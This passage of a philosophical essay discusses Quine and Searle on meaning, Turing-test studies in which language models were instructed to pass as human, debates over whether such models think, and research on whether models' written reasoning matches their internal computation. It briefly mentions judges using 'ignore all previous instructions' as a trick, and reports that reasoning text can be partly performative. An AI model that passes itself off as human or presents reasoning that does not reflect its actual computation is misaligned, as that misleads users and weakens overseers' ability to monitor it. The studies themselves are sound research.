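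Quine seems never to have published a reply that names Searle. The nearest thing is a passage in *Pursuit of Truth* where he mentions critics who regard the indeterminacy of translation as a *reductio ad absurdum* of his behaviourism. He agrees that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denies that it is absurd, and repeats his usual reason for being a behaviourist about language, that we learn it from what people observably do. He doesn't name the critics and may not have been thinking of Searle's article, since he had already published a sentence from the passage in 1987, the year the article came out, according to Hossein Khani's citation in *Quine and First-Person Authority*.

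People usually believe you when you say what you mean by a word, but they may ask for evidence when a stranger says what you mean. Hossein Khani says that Quine never explicitly addressed this difference, and suggests that Quine could borrow an account of it from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this account, you haven't mastered a word like "means" until you can apply it to other people by watching them and to yourself without watching.

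Davidson objected that this only restates the problem, because it would be strange to trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it. But perhaps it isn't so strange, since people can usually say whether they are sitting down without checking in a mirror, and we trust them because they are usually right. Quine could say that speakers are similarly reliable about their own words, since they are the ones who will be using them. They can still be wrong, and someone who says that by "arthritis" they mean a disease of the thigh may accept a doctor's correction. But Quine would need to explain how this reliability works, and Strawson's account doesn't explain it.

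### Who still has something to prove

Searle starts from what he calls mental realism, the assumption that we really do have beliefs and really do mean things by our words. He finds it obvious that he means rabbits by "rabbit", while Quine doesn't think that what seems obvious here counts for much, so their dispute can look like just a difference in intuitions. In a similar exchange about consciousness in the New York Review of Books, Searle and Dennett each thought the other's position was a kind of pathology. Dennett argued that consciousness would remain a mystery until somebody found a "dead obvious intuition" and showed that it was false.

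McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, puts Searle's side well. He thinks that foreigners are no more likely to mean undetached rabbit parts than newly observed electrons are to be positively charged, and that the first-person perspective makes Quine's thesis even less credible. Quine could agree that any sensible linguist should write down "rabbit". His own explanation is that we project our ways of thinking onto other speakers unless we have a reason not to, so a translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers." This explains why the odd translations would seem ridiculous even if Quine were right, but it doesn't show that McGinn is wrong.

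Quine's argument still has a gap. He argues that because we learn language by observing behaviour, there is nothing more to meaning than observable behaviour can reveal. But when he discussed the mind, he treated behaviour only as a symptom of states of nerves, and meaning rabbits by a word could be a state of nerves too.

Quine would answer that the nerves don't help, just as examining a bilingual's brain doesn't show which translation is correct. This is a problem for Searle, who also thinks that meaning is a product of the brain and isn't supernatural, so he needs something in the brain that makes it the case that you mean rabbits and not rabbit stages. A neuroscientist could look for it by asking people which they mean and recording what happens in their brains. But they would all say "rabbits", and a perverse translator could accept every report while still taking the word to mean rabbit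 stages. Searle has never said what else would count as finding it. Quine hasn't proved that it doesn't exist, but the burden of proof is on Searle because he claims that it does.

A critic who wants to use Searle's argument against machines must also explain why we should credit the people next door with meaning but not a robot that talks and hunts just as they do, even if you know from within that you mean rabbits. Searle wrote that cognitive science presupposes that minds are real and knowable, as physics presupposes physical objects. That may be a sensible way to start, but it leaves open which things have minds. He also thought that animals have mental states partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. The commentator who had asked about silicon minds replied that, for chimpanzees, looking like us was "a rather weak fact" to build on.

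The similarity is some evidence, and a robot lacks it. But Searle accepted that something made of different material might also understand, and he left whether it did to empirical research. Until somebody says which causal powers matter and how to detect them, a critic who follows him can fairly say that the robot's conversation doesn't prove the robot means anything by its words, but has no grounds for saying that it means nothing.

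## Language models that are taken for people

Searle and Block had to imagine machines whose written answers nobody could tell from a person's. Large language models now give such answers in short conversations. These programs learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage will continue, and they write each reply by predicting it one small piece at a time.

### Five minutes with a stranger

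In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first models to pass the test in its original form, with a judge, a person and a machine. They recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from a website that pays participants in research. The judge exchanged typed messages with the person and the machine at the same time, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. A typical conversation was eight messages long.

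The researchers told each model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. In some games they also gave it a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the judges, they included the 1960s program ELIZA. Judges who were only guessing would pick ELIZA over the person half the time.

The final version of the study, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added 396 fifteen-minute games, with about 22 messages in each conversation. These games used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired.

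| Program | Chosen over the person, 5-minute games | Chosen over the person, 15-minute games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing a character | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no character | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | not tested |

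So the judges usually recognised ELIZA, but they couldn't reliably pick out the person when the other witness was a model playing a character. (Some of those who fell for ELIZA thought that an AI wouldn't be so rude.)

The 73 per cent is odd because a perfect imitation should score about 50. Anyone who knew that judges prefer GPT-4.5 could identify the person nearly three times in four by choosing whichever one the judge rejected. So, strictly speaking, the model's behaviour was distinguishable from a person's. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person could beat another in the same way.

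Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had expected them to, in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about the weather was one of the least effective methods. The question resembles one of Quine's checkpoints, but the judge couldn't see the weather where the witness was, and so couldn't check the answer.

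### Longer and stricter tests

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit. They predicted that the model, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They also asked the model to write its own instructions for seeming human. In the San Diego study, the researchers had written the character, so they may have deserved some of the credit.

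Of the 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the model and three were undecided. Many trusted colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human being. They mentioned it in 23 of their judgements on single answers, but only two of those judgements were right, because the colloquial answers were usually the model's.

The games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions and also had to answer somebody else's, so the test was less searching than its length suggests. The researchers told the model how long the person's answer was, so that length wouldn't give it away. With only 36 games, judges who could pick out the person three times in five might easily have produced the same result. The San Diego games are better evidence, though they lasted only fifteen minutes.

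A stricter test is to imitate a particular person in front of people who know them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that drew on ten years of one author's messages and tested it on 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. These judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the judges preferred the system in seven. Neither result is clearly different from guessing. The test was a game with a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop people asking what they gave each other for their birthdays. Such questions are the most obvious way for a friend to detect an impostor.

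Machines do worse at passing for people when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 84 per cent of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. They also correctly classified about 70 per cent of the dialogues between two people, so they weren't just labelling every dialogue as one with a machine.

### Quine's doubt about the test

Quine doubted in 1994 that a machine could ever pass. He was wrong if passing means that ordinary judges can't pick out the person in a short typed conversation. But he was right that a lifetime in a culture would matter, because judges asked about people's days, jobs, opinions and feelings far more often than about chess.

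He doesn't seem to have expected that a machine could get this background second-hand. Putnam's robot had to grow up among people, whereas a language model learns from what people have written about growing up, falling in love and having the wind on their faces. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is why questions about human experience worked so badly.

The models matched people only in a few dozen typed messages between strangers, which is still a small part of what people do. Harnad's version of the typed test requires a correspondence that could last a lifetime, and his next level requires a body. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. None of this shows that a machine can't do better, and the no-ceiling claim looks more plausible than in 1994.

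The results also support Quine's view that how well a machine thinks is separate from how closely it resembles a person. GPT-4.5 passed when it was given a character to play and failed when it wasn't, but instructions to use slang probably didn't make it think better. GPT-4o without a character did no better than ELIZA, though it can translate a letter or write a computer program and ELIZA can't. Judges were also unusually accurate when they decided that a witness was human because the witness didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen comments that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The problems these models can solve are better evidence of whether they think than their results on this test.

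### Opposite conclusions

Philosophers and scientists who agree about what language models can do still disagree about whether the models think. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who conclude that models show signs of thinking because they have passed a test, people who agree that models have passed but deny that they think, and people who deny that models have passed.

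Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments that start from low-level facts about how a model computes, such as that it is just a program for predicting the next word. One could equally say that a person is just a lot of cells exchanging signals. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also argue that people who dismiss models in this way need to give further justification.

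Other critics argue that models don't think because they lack something thinkers need, such as a body. Cappelen and Dever reply that models have it or that thinkers don't need it, often pointing out how much people differ from each other. They treat the models' abilities as evidence of thought, not as its definition. They set aside the question of consciousness, so their view is compatible with models feeling nothing.

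In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (a different Bergen from the one who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks, who concluded that current models already have general intelligence. Their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads. The four think we should do the same with machines, which is Turing's argument from parity. They also say that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence. This is close to the degree view, though they deny that a pocket calculator has any general intelligence.

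Their evidence goes well beyond the imitation game. They distinguish three levels, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two, and pointed out that hardly any human reaches the third.

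### The replies

The best reply came from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says that the inference depends on everything else we know. In a shop, a quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit is real, but it wouldn't be if you learned that many people had been working hard to make fake fruit. We know that other people have human brains and that engineers built language models.

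This is a serious point, and it applies especially to language models, because they are trained on what people have written. If a model says that it felt lonely at the weekend, its training explains the remark whether or not it feels or thinks anything. But the point has less force for problem-solving. A model can copy the way people talk about proofs without being able to prove anything, but if it keeps producing correct proofs of statements that nobody had proved before, copying doesn't explain its success well.

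Maudlin also relied on Block's table. When people objected that the table would be bigger than the universe, Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers and be much smaller. Here Maudlin assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain what language models do by a known mechanism, without adding understanding or intelligence, because engineers built them to predict text. We have no such explanation for people, since nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought.

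If neuroscientists someday explained everything people do in terms of neurons, Vannacci's argument would seem to give us a reason to stop crediting people with understanding. Yet Quine, who thought that physiology might explain everything that a thought explains, didn't conclude that nobody thinks. "It predicts the next word" also explains less than it seems to. It describes what the engineers trained the model to do, and being able to do arithmetic helps with that when the next word is the answer to a calculation. But it doesn't explain how the model gets from a question about 17 times 24 to "408".

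Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes, which Block would accept. Their best example is a study in which people and models rated how reliable news sources were. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

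That is good evidence that the models were working differently, but it is still evidence from behaviour. The researchers found the difference by looking at more than the final ratings, so the example shows only that a small sample of behaviour is a poor guide. A different process may also still be thinking, as Block's Martians illustrate. The three also played down the mathematical problems that models had solved by early 2026, arguing that the models were mostly recombining known techniques. AI systems have since solved much harder and more famous problems, so that part of their case is out of date.

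*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that most people in this debate argue about one mental capacity at a time instead of defending or attacking AI minds in general. That seems sensible, because someone could accept what the news study found about judgement under uncertainty and still hold that the same model reasons well about geometry.

### Writing before answering

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. If you ask for 17 times 24, the model may first produce a few lines about adding twenty seventeens and four more seventeens. Users often don't see these lines. Engineers encourage this partly through training that rewards the model when its final answer is right, often without checking the reasoning before it.

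The text helps because of how a model works. In each cycle, it reads everything written so far, does a limited amount of computation and adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Then it starts again with the longer text:

new text = old text + the token computed from the old text

Some problems need more computation than fits into one cycle. By writing down a partial result, the model can use it in later cycles.

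Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when you lose your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You might work out that twenty seventeens are 340, write "340", and forget how you got it. Someone reading the board later would see the results but not all of the working.

Other people might even misread what you write on the board. Suppose you always write numbers ten too high and subtract the ten when you read them. To add 340 and 68 and get 408, you would write "350" and "78", which would look like nonsense to everyone else. Levy and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a model's written reasoning stores information the model uses next, and that readers shouldn't treat it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. The example shows that the text can differ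 from the computation, but finding out how often it does requires experiments.

### Whether the text matches the computation

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues compared the written reasoning of two large models with the models' internal activity. They trained a probe, a small program that uses this activity partway through the reasoning to predict which of four answers the model will finally give. They also used another language model to identify, from the text alone, which answer the reasoning had reached so far.

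On questions that mostly require remembering facts, the probe could predict the model's answer with high accuracy almost from the start, while the reader of the text could do so only much later. The text still presented the question as open when the answer was already largely settled. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together.

The researchers measured the difference in how quickly the two improved as the text got longer. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the figures were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227. When the researchers used the probe to stop the models as soon as an answer was settled, they could cut up to 80 per cent of the text on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones without losing much accuracy.

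So only some of the reasoning is for show. Models wrote that they had noticed a mistake or had a sudden insight almost only in answers during which the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. This suggests that such statements often aren't just for show, even though models could have learned to write them by imitating people.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. They cut a solution off at each step and had the model finish it 50 times from there, to see how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in its setup, and this had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.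 The two remarks look much alike, and language models were only moderately good at picking out the important steps from the text.

A step that makes no difference on this measure may still be necessary. If the model is almost certain to write "340" next, writing it doesn't change the odds of reaching 408, even though the calculation depends on it. The study therefore shows that readers are bad at spotting which steps change the odds of reaching an answer, but it doesn't show that the other steps are unnecessary.

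*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similarly mixed results. Models that produce long reasoning generally describe what they are doing more accurately than other models do, but their descriptions are still not entirely accurate.

### An inner language at last?

The written reasoning looks like the inner speech that the critic said machines lacked. It is in ordinary language, it comes before the answer, and the person asking may never see it. If thinking requires inner speech, these models seem to meet that requirement.

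Anyone with access to the machine, however, can read this inner speech. The model produces it in the same way as it produces its answers, and it is private only because somebody decided not to show it to the user. This fits the view Watson once held, that thought is mostly speech too slight for us to notice. But it doesn't give the critic an inner language that behaviour can't reveal, because the hidden text is itself behaviour.

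The critic could reject the model's written reasoning as inner language because it doesn't always match the computation that produces the answer. But by that standard, a person's inner speech might not qualify either. Nobody has checked whether the words that go through your head while you choose a restaurant determine the choice, and you may have made it before the words began.

A model also doesn't need to write out its reasoning to pass for human. Engineers didn't train GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 to reason at length before replying, yet both passed, just as people with little inner speech manage ordinary conversation. On the recall questions, a model's answer could be largely settled before it had written much reasoning, which suggests that much of the processing that produces the answer happens outside the text.

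A critic who means a language of thought will look for it in the model's internal activity. The probe found information about the coming answer there, but something can contain information without containing a language, as a tree's rings contain information about its age without forming sentences. Fodor's code has symbols that combine according to rules, so that "the man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man" use the same parts in a different arrangement. A probe that picks one answer out of four can't show whether a model has or lacks such a code.

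The hidden text therefore makes the critic's position harder to defend, but it doesn't settle whether models think. A critic who accepts the text as inner language has to admit that some machines meet the requirement. If the critic replies that real thinking happens underneath the words, then inner speech is no longer the test, and the critic needs evidence about what happens underneath the words in both models and people.

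### Models and Block's table

Some of that evidence shows that a language model can't be a complete version of Block's table of stored conversations. Shieber calculated that a table as big as the universe would cover less than a minute of speech. LLaMa-3.1 replied to whatever the judges typed for fifteen minutes, and the roughly 405 billion numbers it stores fit on an ordinary hard disk.

But a model could be a smaller store of text with a few ways of combining pieces of it. Boppana and colleagues provide some evidence against this, at least for hard questions. On those questions, the answer wasn't available at the start and became easier to predict as the model reasoned. The table doesn't need such reasoning, because it looks up hard answers the same way as easy ones.

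It is more telling that the probe worked on questions it was not trained on, including harder ones from a different collection. It could do this only if the model's internal activity represents the coming answer in a similar way across many questions. In this respect a model is more like Aunt Bubbles than like the table, whose branches are all separate.

That doesn't make a model's processing much like a person's. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that it needn't be, and that a mind requires only the right overall pattern of inputs and outputs, whatever structure supports it. Block's table is a good reason to doubt that every such structure is enough. But the table doesn't think because it works nothing out during the conversation, and these models apparently do work things out when they answer hard questions.

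Language models are more like a lookup table on easy questions, because they seem mostly to retrieve the answer. People do this too. Someone who has known for years that 12 times 12 is 144 doesn't calculate it again, but nobody concludes from this that they aren't thinking when they work out 17 times 24.
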